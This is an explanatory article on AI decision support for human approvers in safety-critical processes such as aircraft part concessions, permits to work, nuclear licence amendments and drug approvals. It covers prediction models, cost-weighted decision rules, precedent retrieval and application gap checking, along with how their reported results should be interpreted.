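# AI decision support for human approvers in safety-critical approval processes

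## Safety-critical approvals and the records they leave

In a safety-critical approval, a person with formal authority decides that something may go ahead where a mistake could injure or kill people. Engineers approve flawed aircraft parts for use, supervisors approve welding near flammable gas, and regulators approve changes to reactors and the sale of new drugs. AI decision support for these approvers is software that reads a request and offers advice, such as a recommended outcome, a similar earlier case or a list of gaps in the application. Much of this software draws on the records of earlier approvals, so the contents of those records limit the advice it can offer.

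Approvals in very different industries share the same parts. Suppose a supplier drills a hole two millimetres out of place in an aircraft bracket. The supplier's *request* is to deliver the bracket anyway. The *evidence* is anything that bears on whether that is safe, such as measurements, a sketch or a stress calculation. The *criterion* is the standard the bracket has to meet, such as the strength the design calls for. The *approver* is the person with formal authority to accept or refuse the request on safety grounds, and the *disposition* is the recorded outcome, such as use as is, rework, scrap, approve with conditions or refuse. *Conditions* limit an acceptance, perhaps to one aircraft or until the next overhaul. The *rationale* is the approver's recorded reasons for the disposition, and the *record* is the file that holds all of this. A record becomes a *precedent* if an approver consults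 it when deciding a later request.

### Four approval processes

A concession is written permission to use or release a part that does not meet its specification. SupplyOn's *Concession (NCR)* (2020), a manual for Airbus suppliers, includes a checklist for concession requests. Suppliers must give the part, drawing and serial numbers, the location of the flaw to three levels of detail, exact measurements, legible sketches and an exact count of the affected items. They must also consider whether they need a concession at all, for example because no spares are in stock or the part is expensive, so the requests that reach Airbus are not a random sample of flawed parts.

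Airbus then analyses the request and gives it a final status. "Accepted" means that Airbus will take the part as made, and "scrap/rejected" means that it will not take the part. "Refused" means that a concession was the wrong process for the problem, so treating it as "unsafe" when training software on these files would teach the software a mistake.

Manufacturers also hand some of these decisions to their suppliers. *Requirements for Supplier Material Review Authority* (Wang, 2011) sets out the terms on which Boeing's defence business does so. A supplier with material review authority may decide on minor departures from the design, but it must refer to Boeing anything that affects safety, the fit with a Boeing part, or a part the design classes as critical.

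Each record must hold at least 18 items, including the part number, a description of the flaw, the requirement it violates, a defect code, a disposition code and the name of whoever decided. The rationale is not one of the 18. Wang separately requires one when a supplier uses a part as is, and an explanation when it scraps a part, but not for rework. Suppliers must be able to search their records by eight of the items, including the part number and both codes. The flaw description is not one of the eight, so a supplier can meet Boeing's terms even if nobody can search its archive for similar flaws by description.

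Boeing also controls how some suppliers use precedent. Its own engineers approve the first case of each defect, and the supplier may reuse that approval only for an identical or less severe flaw, in the same place, on the same part number or its mirror image. Two flaws close together count as a new case. Boeing's engineers must revalidate each precedent at least every 18 months, and they can mark an approval as not reusable. Wang sets no deadline for a disposition, which may take hours if it is routine or weeks if it needs a new stress analysis.

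A permit to work covers a hazardous job such as welding, entering a tank or cutting into a pipe that carries something dangerous. According to *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, a permit typically states the job's scope and location, its hazards, the control measures, the isolations (valves shut, circuits disconnected) and any related work happening at the same time. One person requests the permit, an authorised person checks and issues it, and the holder accepts it and signs it off when the work ends. A permit for high-risk work may last only 12 hours or until the end of the shift, so the approver often has to decide within the working day. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns in *Why are permit to work systems important?* that permits can pile up at the start of a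 shift and that issuing one does not by itself make a job safe.

In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. The public inquiry named a failure in a key management system as one of the primary causes and listed several deficiencies in how the platform handled permits (Kołodziejski, 2022).

Permit files can be incomplete, and even when they show that work was approved, they may contain little about why. In *Permit to Work Systems*, HSE tells its assessors to check whether a chemical plant keeps all its permits. In *Permits Around the World*, Barrett and Scott reviewed practice at around 90 oil and gas sites and found that most companies filed their permits, but generally kept a single copy without the supporting isolation certificates. Some companies filed completed jobs together with suspended ones. People sometimes seemed to tick boxes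 rather than assess hazards, and at some sites the only precaution on every permit was an instruction to "work safely".

The file for a reactor licence amendment is far fuller. When the owner of a US nuclear plant wants to change its licence, for example to raise power output, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must first approve the change. Under NRC's *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020), staff check that the application is fit to review, publish a notice for comment, examine the technical case, put questions to the owner and write a safety evaluation. The evaluation describes the change, the rules that apply and why the change satisfies them, in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the case to understand the reasoning. Staff normally draft it early, leaving gaps, and then ask the owner questions to fill them. The final version omits these questions, so a reader who wants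 to know what worried the reviewers has to find the separate correspondence.

NRC reviewers may also rely on precedent. They must check that it suits the new request and meets current expectations, and they must explain any decision not to follow a precedent that the owner cites. Reviewing a power increase involves about 120 technical areas and 17 technical branches, according to Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*. The NRC now allows 12 months for most amendments to operating reactors' licences and one month for emergencies, from the end of the acceptance check to the final safety evaluation.

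Drug approval works on a similar scale. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal studies, clinical trial results, manufacturing details and a proposed label. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and other specialists write reviews, and a senior official weighs the benefits against the risks and signs the decision. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency generally aims to decide within ten months of the end of a 60-day filing period, or six months if the drug has priority. Approval can carry conditions, such as a further trial or limits on who may dispense the drug. The FDA has long published its reviews of the drugs it approved, but it kept most of its refusal letters confidential until 2025, so outsiders can learn much more from its approvals than from its refusals.

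### Inspection, advice and the approval of AI agents

Inspectors establish the facts that approvers use to make decisions. Boeing's terms require different qualifications for the two jobs. The quality staff who document a flaw and later verify the repair need a high school diploma and a year's relevant experience, while the engineers who choose the disposition need an engineering degree. For example, an inspector measures how far a hole is out of place, and an engineer decides whether the error matters. Software that finds cracks in photographs of turbine blades automates inspection, but an approver still has to decide whether the cracks matter.

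Advice concerns the decision itself but doesn't change who has the authority to make it. Approvers already take a lot of advice from stress engineers, safety departments and lawyers, and the person who signs remains the approver, though what a signature means in law is a separate matter. In practice, advisers can end up acting as approvers. Safety staff at some of the sites Barrett and Scott visited said others used them as the final check on whether conditions were safe, although the operations staff knew the site better.

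"Approval" also refers to a newer activity involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing files or sending messages. Some agents stop to ask the user's permission before a risky step. The agent makes the request, about its own action, and usually supplies most of the evidence. The user may have no written criterion and may record no reasons. In decision support for approvers, by contrast, a person or company makes the request, and the AI system advises the person who decides.

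### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

An approver can make two kinds of error. Wrongful approval means approving something that is not acceptably safe, and wrongful refusal means refusing something that is. These errors harm different people. If an engineer scraps a sound bracket, the manufacturer loses the part and some time, but if the engineer passes a weak one, passengers may die.

If *q* is the probability that the bracket is not acceptably safe, *A* the cost of a wrongful approval and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal, then approving has an expected cost of *qA* and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*R*. Approving costs less only when *q* is below *R*/(*A* + *R*). If a bracket costs $10,000 and an accident $100 million, the engineer should refuse once the chance of a dangerous flaw passes about one in 10,000. Few approvers do this calculation, and they have other options,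 such as asking for more evidence or ordering a repair. Some approval criteria also leave out cost. The NRC, for example, typically has to find reasonable assurance that a plant can run without endangering the public.

Wrongly refusing approval is not always much less harmful than wrongly granting it. Putting off maintenance can leave a plant more dangerous than doing it would. A regulator that turns down a good drug denies patients a treatment that could have helped them.

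Pressure for speed is easiest to see in US nuclear licensing. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set fixed deadlines, including at most 18 months for a decision on a new reactor. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reported for Reuters that the agency was also proposing narrower environmental reviews. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) lists fixed caps on review fees, in force from October 2026, and leaves the fixed deadlines to a later rule. NRC managers have cut estimates of review time and resources by at least 15 percent. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes another rule, which aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year instead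 of the several years they often took, and which leaves the safety standards unchanged. Even before these changes, the NRC had to explain missed timeliness targets to Congress.

Time pressure tends to favor approval, even though a refusal would also meet the deadline. The application already makes the case for approval, and reviewers spend much of their time looking for problems with it. If they stop early, the problems they miss are mostly reasons to refuse or add conditions. Reviewers who refuse must also defend their decision to an applicant who has spent money on the request. In manufacturing, the applicant's spending can grow while the decision is pending. Boeing, for example, lets suppliers continue other work on a flawed part, at their own risk, until they receive the disposition.

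Blame can instead push a drug regulator toward caution, because people can identify the patients harmed by an approved drug but not those who died because the regulator delayed one. The regulator may then refuse or delay too many drugs, and pressure for speed would partly correct this. Decision times alone cannot show whether excessive caution is more common than approving drugs too readily.

### How software learns from records

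Software that predicts dispositions generally relies on supervised learning. Developers collect past cases, each with a description (the part number, the type and size of the flaw) and a label, which is the answer the software should give, such as "use as is". An algorithm adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its answers fit the labels well, and the developers test the model on cases they held back. The label is what an approver decided, and the file may not show whether the part was in fact safe.

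Such a model typically produces a probability, say 0.9 that the approver would choose "use as is". The model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that approvers choose "use as is" for about 90 percent of the requests to which it gives 0.9. In symbols, P(*Y* = 1 | *p̂* = *p*) = *p*, where *p̂* is the predicted probability and *Y* is 1 when the approver makes that choice. Calibration is useful but is a weak test by itself. If approvers chose "use as is" for 85 percent of requests, a model that gave 0.85 every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling requests apart. A calibrated prediction of the approver's choice also does not give the chance that the part is unsafe, which is the *q* in the comparison of costs.

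Developers train a large language model on a vast body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, then train it further to follow instructions. The model can read a free-text rationale, compare two descriptions of a flaw and draft an evaluation without the coded fields that older methods need. But it can also write a fluent rationale that has no basis in the file.

Developers can give such a model an organisation's records by training it on them, which changes the numbers inside it, or by letting it look them up. In the second approach, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds files that seem relevant and adds their text to the question without changing the model. The AI tools that Nakanishi describes at the NRC likewise work from curated collections of documents. Training can capture patterns across thousands of cases, but the trained model cannot reliably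 name the case behind an answer. With retrieval, the approver can open the cited record and check it, provided the search found the right one. The choice also matters when a precedent lapses, as Boeing's do if nobody revalidates them within 18 months. An administrator can remove a lapsed record from a searchable archive the same day, but a model trained on that record may continue to reflect it until developers retrain the model.

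## Predicting the decision an approver would make

The most direct way to use an archive of past dispositions to advise approvers is to train a model to predict what an approver would decide about a new request, then show that prediction as a recommendation. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States, sets out the steps for a similar task. Staff at nuclear plants file thousands of condition reports a year, about anything from a leaking pump to a late arrival at a training session, and screeners decide how serious each one is and who should deal with it. Developers could follow the same steps with files on flawed aircraft parts.

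### From past cases to a recommendation

Developers start by gathering past cases and sorting their fields. Some fields become *features*, the facts the model may use, such as a turbine blade's part number, the type of flaw, its length and its distance from the blade's edge. Another field, the disposition, becomes the label.

A model can use a field as a feature only if someone fills it in before the decision. For example, a repair order number is added to the file after an engineer has chosen rework. A model trained on this number will predict rework almost perfectly in tests on old files, then fail on new requests, where the field is still empty. EPRI lists this kind of data leakage among the failures in its survey of utilities. At one utility, engineers had made the same decision earlier in some cases than in others, so developers had to work out what the engineers knew at the time of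 each decision and remove everything else from the file.

Free text has to be converted to numbers before a model can use it. The simplest method counts how often each word appears, while newer ones also account for the words around it. Handwritten rules tend to work worse. In EPRI's example, a rule that treats the phrase "high-pressure safety injection" as a sign of danger will also flag text about an operator who came late to a class on that system.

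Training then fits a model that predicts the label from the features. One of the simplest models is a decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a crack is longer than two millimetres. The training algorithm chooses questions that separate the dispositions, often using Gini impurity to measure how mixed a group of cases is. Gini impurity is *G* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of the group with disposition *k*. *G* is 0 if engineers scrapped every part in a group, and 0.5 if they scrapped half and used the other half as is. The algorithm tries many possible questions, keeps the one that most reduces the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size, and then repeats the search inside each group.

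Suppose the answers for a new blade lead to a final group of 20 past cases, in which engineers used 14 parts as is, reworked one and scrapped five. The tree then gives probabilities of 70 percent for use as is, 5 percent for rework and 25 percent for scrap. These figures are rough, because five scrapped parts out of 20 are consistent with an underlying scrap rate anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent. If developers let the tree keep splitting until each group held a single case, every probability would be 0 or 100 percent. EPRI warns that a model can become more accurate overall while its probabilities move towards these extremes, so that it makes more of its errors with high confidence.

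Finally, a decision rule turns the probabilities into a recommendation. The simplest rule picks the most probable disposition, which for this blade is "use as is". That rule makes the fewest errors if the probabilities are right, but it treats wrongly scrapping a part and wrongly using one as equally bad.

### The Smart Expert System

*Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such predictions for gas turbine repair and uses a more cautious rule. The team, from TU Berlin and Siemens Energy, posted the paper in September 2026, but it cites web pages accessed in May 2022, so the system and its results are probably about four years older than the paper.

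Gas turbine parts wear out sooner than the turbine, so operators send them for repair. Inspectors document the damage, and an engineer looks up each defect in a repair manual that gives the appropriate action. The manual mainly covers standard damage, so when a part has a rare defect or a complicated pattern of defects, an expert inspects it and uses experience to decide what to do. The company records these decisions, and every year or two its engineers update the manual with what they have learned.

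The Smart Expert System applies a digital version of the manual's rules to defects the manual covers, and uses a decision tree trained on the experts' past decisions for those it omits. The tree thus handles the cases on which a new engineer would most want an experienced colleague's opinion. A further set of rules, specific to each workshop and customer, estimates whether a part is worth repairing.

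The tree chooses among three dispositions: "use as is" if the part needs no repair, "rework" if it needs further repair, and "scrap" if it is beyond repair or not worth repairing. About half the training cases were "use as is". Zhu and colleagues chose a decision tree because engineers can follow the questions that lead to each recommendation. EPRI rates decision trees a poor fit for nuclear condition reports, but those are mostly free text and may need several labels each, whereas this system has only three possible outcomes.

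Recommending too mild a disposition could destroy a turbine, so the system favours more severe ones. It checks scrap first, then rework, then "use as is", and recommends the first whose probability exceeds a threshold. In the paper's example, the threshold is 30 percent and the tree gives probabilities of 40 percent for "use as is", 22 percent for rework and 38 percent for scrap. The system recommends scrap, although "use as is" is the most probable. With three dispositions, at least one must have a probability of a third or more, so a 30 percent threshold always produces a recommendation. Zhu and colleagues offer 30 percent only as an illustration and do not give the threshold used to produce their results.

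On data from a gas turbine company, the cautious rule cut the *underestimation ratio* from 8.0% to 5.0%. This ratio is the share of all predictions that are milder than the expert's disposition, such as "use as is" for a part that the expert scrapped.

The other measure, the *F1 score*, combines two simpler ones. For scrap, *precision* is the share of the model's scrap predictions that match the expert's decision, and *recall* is the share of the parts scrapped by experts that the model also predicts as scrap. Then

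F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score, an average of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot score well by labeling every part scrap. If experts scrapped one part in ten, such a model would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of 18%. When there are several dispositions, developers can average the scores in different ways, and Zhu and colleagues do not say which they used. The cautious rule lowered their F1 by 0.5%, to 88.5%.

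The underestimation ratio of 5.0% is low partly because its denominator includes predictions for sound parts, which the system cannot underestimate. If the test cases had the same mix as the training cases, experts reworked or scrapped about half of the parts, and the system's advice was too mild for about one in ten of those. The ratio also gives recommending "rework" for a scrapped part the same weight as recommending "use as is", which is presumably more dangerous.

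Both measures count the expert's decision as correct, though it may be wrong. The paper doesn't report how often two experts agree on the same part, which would be useful to know because a model can hardly be expected to match one expert better than another expert does. EPRI estimates that people who screen nuclear condition reports are 95 to 99 percent accurate on most decisions, but bases this only on anecdotal experience.

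Engineers the team interviewed wanted suggestions they could revise, so the final decision stays with them. When an engineer changes a recommendation, the system stores the correction with the request and the original prediction. Developers use these corrections to adjust the tree. They also retrain it from scratch at intervals so that it can learn about new kinds of defect.

An engineer's correction is clear evidence of disagreement, but an uncorrected recommendation is harder to interpret. The engineer may have studied the part and agreed, or may have accepted the recommendation without much thought. If developers treat every uncorrected recommendation as a confirmed label, they train the next version of the model partly on the previous version's output. They could limit this by having engineers decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation.

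The model also has to be retrained when the criterion changes. If engineers halve the maximum crack length they will accept, many old "use as is" labels become wrong. EPRI suggests having people re-review some of the old cases under the new rules, or letting the software handle fewer cases until enough new ones accumulate.

### Counting the cost of each error

A fixed threshold takes no account of how much worse one error is than another. The expected-cost rule does. For each disposition *d* that the system could recommend, it computes

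*C*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *c*(*d*, *s*),

where *P*(*s*) is the probability that *s* is the right disposition, *c*(*d*, *s*) is the cost of choosing *d* when *s* is right, and the sum runs over every possible *s*. *C*(*d*) is the average cost of choosing *d* for many requests with these same probabilities. Recommending the disposition with the lowest *C*(*d*) each time therefore gives the lowest average cost overall.

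The blade from earlier had a 70 percent chance of use as is, 5 percent of rework and 25 percent of scrap. Neither scrap nor rework reaches 30 percent, so the cautious rule recommends use as is. The table adds invented costs, which are zero for the right disposition.

| Recommendation | Part is good (70%) | Part needs rework (5%) | Part should be scrapped (25%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
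| Use as is | 0 | 20 | 100 | 26 |
| Rework | 2 | 0 | 60 | 16.4 |
| Scrap | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3.65 |

Using the part as is gives an average loss of 0.05 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 26, while scrapping it gives 0.70 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 = 3.65. The 30 percent rule therefore leads to the option with the highest average loss, about seven times the lowest.

The same costs imply a much lower threshold. Leaving rework aside, and using the same calculation as for the misdrilled bracket, scrapping is cheaper once the chance that the part should be scrapped exceeds 5/(100 + 5), or about 4.8 percent. A threshold of 30 percent would be right only if using a bad part cost about 2.3 times as much as scrapping a good one. For a part that could wreck a turbine, the ratio is probably far higher.

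The best choice can change with the costs, so someone with the right knowledge has to set them. The table assumes that a part beyond repair usually goes back into service after rework. If the workshop would nearly always notice the problem, the cost of reworking such a part might be 6 instead of 60. Rework would then have an expected cost of 2.9 and become the best choice. If another inspection cost 1 and resolved the uncertainty, it would be better than all three options.

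A low threshold also requires more precise probability estimates. To apply a 4.8 percent threshold, the model has to distinguish a 3 percent chance of scrap from a 7 percent chance, and 20 past cases are too few for that. Even if engineers had scrapped none of the 20, the underlying rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent. The rule is still useful here because it shows that the archive holds too few similar cases to justify using the part as is.

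EPRI uses the same reasoning to decide when software may screen a condition report without a person. In its example, automating a report correctly saves $100 and automating it wrongly costs $2,400. Expected savings equal expected losses when 100*p* = 2,400(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the software is right, so *p* must be at least 96 percent. If a plant lowered the threshold to 95 percent and automated another 100 reports as a result, it would save $9,500 on the 95 correct ones and lose $12,000 on the five errors, a net loss of $2,500.

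EPRI nevertheless advises plants to start with a stricter threshold, which leaves more reports to people, and to relax it as evidence builds up. This is partly because a model's probabilities are almost always miscalibrated on real cases, and partly because a single conspicuous error could destroy trust in the system.

### Other systems trained on engineers' decisions

The closest parallel to the Smart Expert System comes from defence electronics. *Predictive Model for Electrical Assembly Manufacturing Defect Dispositions* (Rodriguez, 2022) used 22,508 records from January 2019 to June 2022 to predict whether engineers would rework a faulty assembly, replace a component, retest it, scrap it or find no defect. The best model, a random forest, was right 89 percent of the time. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data.

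The 89 percent accuracy should be compared with the 68 percent that a model would get by always predicting minor rework, the most common disposition. Rodriguez therefore also measured balanced accuracy, which averages the recall for each disposition so that rare ones count as much as common ones. On this measure, the baseline scored 17 percent, a single decision tree 61 percent and the random forest 72 percent. The best model therefore missed more than a quarter of cases on average across dispositions. An approver who knew only the 89 percent figure would probably trust the model too much on unusual defects.

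Nuclear plants have gone furthest in using such predictions in their daily work. One utility in EPRI's survey trained IBM's Watson software on 750 condition reports in which staff had marked the phrases that pointed to each classification. In a pilot, the software got a report's priority right 82.8 percent of the time, its severity 75.9 percent, and both together 62.1 percent. After more training and feedback, the figures rose to 96.9, 83.1 and 80.0 percent. The review group began using the recommendations in August 2020 and concentrated on the exceptions, although the software still got priority, severity or both wrong in about one report in five.

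EPRI does not give a baseline for this utility, but it mentions that at some plants about 98 percent of reports fall into the less serious class. At those plants, a model that put every report in that class would be right more than 96.9 percent of the time. At another utility, fewer than 1 percent of about 410,000 reports were significant.

Results elsewhere in the survey varied. One utility's in-house pilot reached about 79 percent accuracy, which was too low to automate anything. Another utility used its software for recommendations for nearly two years before letting it screen about 20 percent of reports by itself. EPRI reports 100 percent accuracy on severity for those reports but doesn't explain how the utility checked it. Errors also add up when software fills in many fields. If each field is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, only about 60 percent of reports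 with ten fields will be entirely correct.

*Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024) examines how nuclear plants plan and carry out maintenance. It concludes that software is ready to classify or compare documents, but not yet to draft or review them. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the conclusion about drafting and reviewing may be out of date. The problems it reports with classification, including sparse labels and inconsistent data, come from the records, so a better model would not remove them.

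Idaho National Laboratory licenses a tool that gives a confidence score for whether a condition report describes a "condition adverse to quality", meaning a problem that could affect safety or operations. *MIRACLE*, by Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues at the laboratory, advertises the tool as performing 5% better than other products, but doesn't name the products or the measure.

Developers can also use past decisions to test a model that was not trained on them. *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) describes work at Ontario Power Generation that prompted a language model to sort station records into safety-related and other, and compared several wordings of the prompt on records that already had labels. This approach suits a plant with a few hundred reliable labels, which may be enough to check a model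 but too few to train one.

Some systems use what happened after past decisions. *SENTRY* (2026) assesses changes to computer systems at financial institutions, and one of its features is a score based on the incidents that followed similar changes. *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (2024) estimates how rework affects the yield of usable LEDs, so its advice can differ from past practice where that practice was wasteful. LED makers can measure yield soon after the decision, whereas a weak aircraft bracket may take years to fail or never fail.

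### Predicting whether a concession will succeed

For aerospace concessions, the published work is mainly proposals. *Agentic Digital Thread for Managing the Non-Conformities in Manufacturing of Aerospace Products* (Veluri and Gopala Krishnan, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, proposes a set of AI agents that would search past concessions, draft reports and predict whether a new concession will be accepted. The abstract describes the system as predicting acceptance "with high confidence" but gives no figures. A model can be confident and wrong, so confidence alone would not show that the predictions are accurate.

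*Digital Thread for Non-Conformities in Aerospace Product Manufacturing Lifecycle* (2025), an earlier white paper by the same two engineers and their colleagues at Infosys, explains the design. When a request arrives, the software retrieves similar past concessions. A "Concession Acceptance Predictor" then scores how likely acceptance is, based on past decisions and variables such as the material, the type of deviation and its effect on the part's function. A language model drafts a report with a recommended disposition and an engineering rationale. The score is meant to let engineers concentrate on the cases that need more work.

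The white paper gives neither test results nor the number of concessions the model was trained on. Its list of variables includes the "resolution outcome", which is not yet known when a new request comes in, so it can only be the label. The findings of a stress analysis would also have to be left out of the inputs if engineers carry out the analysis after they see the score.

Developers would also have to decide what counts as acceptance. They would need to keep Airbus's "refused" requests separate from its rejected parts and include any conditions in the label. Without those conditions, the model would treat a part accepted for one flight the same as one accepted for the life of the aircraft.

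## Finding precedents and checking applications for gaps

Software can also find similar earlier requests, show what approvers decided and why, and list what the new application lacks. It can do this without predicting or recommending a decision, which the approver still has to make. The approver can check the software's output by opening a cited record or looking in the application for an item reported missing.

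### Case-based reasoning

Much of this software derives from case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gives the example of a drilling engineer who has experienced two blowouts. When measurements from a new well match those from one of the blowouts, the engineer remembers a mistake made then and avoids repeating it.

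Aamodt and Plaza introduced a four-step cycle: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Suppose a supplier asks to deliver a bracket with a misplaced hole. The software *retrieves* similar past requests. It *reuses* the disposition and rationale from the most similar one, adjusting them for any differences, such as a thicker bracket. An engineer *revises* the result by testing it and correcting any errors. The software then *retains* the finished case for future searches.

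To retrieve cases, the software needs a measure of similarity. A common one is a weighted average,

*S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well two cases match on feature *i*, and *wᵢ* is that feature's importance. Suppose the part number has a weight of 3, the hole's location 4, the size of the error 2 and the material 1. Precedent A concerns the same part, but with the hole in a different area, so it scores 1, 0.2, 1 and 1 on the four features. Precedent B concerns a different part with a hole in the same place, and scores 0, 1, 0.9 and 1. Both have a similarity of 0.68. If engineers move one point of weight from part number to location, A falls to 0.60 and B rises to 0.78. The weights therefore decide which precedent the approver sees first. Under Boeing's terms, a supplier could not reuse B's approval however high it scored, because it concerns a different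 part number.

The revise step is harder in approvals than in many other fields. *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* describes revising a suggested solution either by trying it in the real world or by having a teacher evaluate it. A bracket may take decades to fail, so an archive of concessions mostly contains solutions that only the approver, in the teacher's role, has checked.

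A language model with document retrieval can do the same work without anyone coding each case by hand. A separate model first converts every record into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The search program converts the new request in the same way and compares the lists, often by their cosine similarity, (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. It passes the closest records to the language model, which drafts a comparison with the new request. The approver corrects the draft, and the archive stores the finished file. This saves a great deal of labour, but the weights are now implicit in the embedding, so no engineer has chosen how much the hole's location should count.

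### Matching cases by their reasons

Two requests can have almost the same wording and still need opposite decisions. Suppose a supervisor approved this permit: "Weld a pipe support to the outside of tank 4. Tank drained and cleaned." A new request reads: "Weld a pipe support to the outside of tank 4. Tank drained, not cleaned." The two share 13 of their 14 words, but residue in the uncleaned tank may give off vapour that the heat of welding could ignite. A request to grind the shell of "vessel 9, emptied and washed out last night" shares far fewer words with the approved permit but is a better match for it, because both containers were emptied and cleaned, which makes the work safe.

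Researchers in AI and law have worked on this problem since the 1980s. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, a program that used earlier court cases to argue about trade secrets. HYPO represented a dispute by its *dimensions*, which are facts that strengthen or weaken one side by degrees. For example, the more outsiders a company has told about its secret, the weaker its claim that a rival stole it. HYPO ranked earlier cases by the dimensions they shared with the new dispute, then built arguments for both sides, including the differences each side could use to dismiss the other's precedents.

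A similar program for approvals would show the strongest precedent for accepting a request next to the strongest one for refusing it. Dimensions would suit flawed parts because many of the relevant facts come in degrees. If engineers accepted a hole that was two millimetres off, the case for accepting a one-millimetre error in the same location is at least as strong, provided nothing else has changed. Boeing's rule that an approval can't be reused when the new flaw is more severe follows the same logic.

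Ashley and Rissland intended the method for fields that may lack strong causal theories. Engineers can calculate the stress in a bracket, so a precedent mainly helps them find the right analysis faster. Supervisors who judge whether a crew's precautions are sufficient have less theory to rely on and may depend more on earlier cases.

CATO, which Ashley developed with Vincent Aleven in the 1990s to teach law students, used *factors* instead of dimensions. A factor is present or absent, and it favours one side. CATO also linked factors to the broader concerns they support, which helps show whether a difference between two cases matters.

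*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into exact rules. A factor is a *distinction* if it favours the precedent's outcome and appears only in the precedent, or if it favours the opposite outcome and appears only in the new case. Roughly, a distinction is *significant* if the case without that factor contains nothing else that serves the same purpose.

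In the tank example, "cleaned" is a distinction because it favours approval and appears only in the precedent. It supports the concern that vapour in the tank cannot ignite. If the crew had filled the uncleaned tank with nitrogen, which keeps out the oxygen a fire needs, the new request would have another factor supporting that concern, and the distinction would not be significant. The request includes no such factor, so the supervisor should not rely on the old approval.

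Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could apply the rules. They generated pairs of trade secret cases with four factors each, gave the models CATO's map of factors and concerns, and computed the right answers with an ordinary program. Each task had 253 problems. All the models listed the distinctions perfectly. Five "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were right 65 to 92 percent of the time about whether a given distinction could be emphasized or explained away. When asked for every significant distinction, they were right only 11 to 34 percent of the time.

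In the last task, one missing or extra item made the whole answer wrong. Both errors counted the same, though an extra item would only take up some of an approver's time, while a missing one could lead to a wrongful approval. The models also date from 2025, so current ones may do much better. A model that did not reason step by step got every problem in that task wrong, which suggests how quickly such scores can change.

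The ordinary program made no mistakes, so a language model could read a request and list its factors, the approver could check the list, and an ordinary program could apply the rules. Someone would first have to write down the factors and concerns for tanks or brackets, which is a lot of work. The archive would also have to contain the reasons for past decisions. Where a file gives none, the software could match only the circumstances.

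### Checking an application for gaps

A gap checker compares an application with a list of what it should contain. Developers can take the list from the rules, from similar successful applications, or from questions reviewers had to ask earlier applicants.

The NRC uses all three in SimplifAI, which *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) describes as the agency's first internal AI tool. According to Nakanishi, NRC staff use it to review power uprates, which are requests to raise a reactor's output. One version, for project managers, checks whether an application covers the required elements before the technical review begins. Another, for technical reviewers, compares the application with precedents and past requests for information. For example, if reviewers asked several earlier plants how higher power would affect the pressure inside the containment building, and a new application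 does not mention this, the reviewer can ask straight away.

Some old questions reflect concerns that reviewers no longer have, so software that repeated every old question could keep unnecessary work going indefinitely. Nakanishi's team is therefore asking which questions are still needed while it assembles the documents.

SimplifAI can also sort an application's technical sections into three groups under the agency's guidance on graded reviews, and give the criterion it used for each. This is closer to making a recommendation than checking for gaps is. If the groups determine how closely staff read each section, a sorting error could cause them to miss a problem.

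There is little evidence that SimplifAI works. Nakanishi offers lessons, such as the value of carefully chosen documents, but no measurements. NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, updated in January 2026, lists the tool as deployed and says that the agency "expects" more timely decisions. In June 2026, Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening reviews. The reduction is described as "months" in the headline of *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). NRC managers were also cutting their time estimates, so faster reviews alone would not show how much AI had helped. A fair test would compare similar applications reviewed with and without the tool, counting both the safety problems found and the days spent.

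Developers have tried a similar approach on offshore permits to work. Their system first looks for missing details, inconsistencies and weak precautions in a permit's hazard analysis and description of the job. It then searches past permits and incident records for further suggestions, and usually gives its advice within minutes. Such a system could help at sites where the only instruction on a permit is to "work safely".

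Users liked the tool's suggestions for hazard analyses and found it useful during planned shutdowns, when crews need many permits at once. But they complained that it missed some specific hazards, showed lessons from unrelated incidents and had a limited search function. They also reported being more productive, though this is only their impression.

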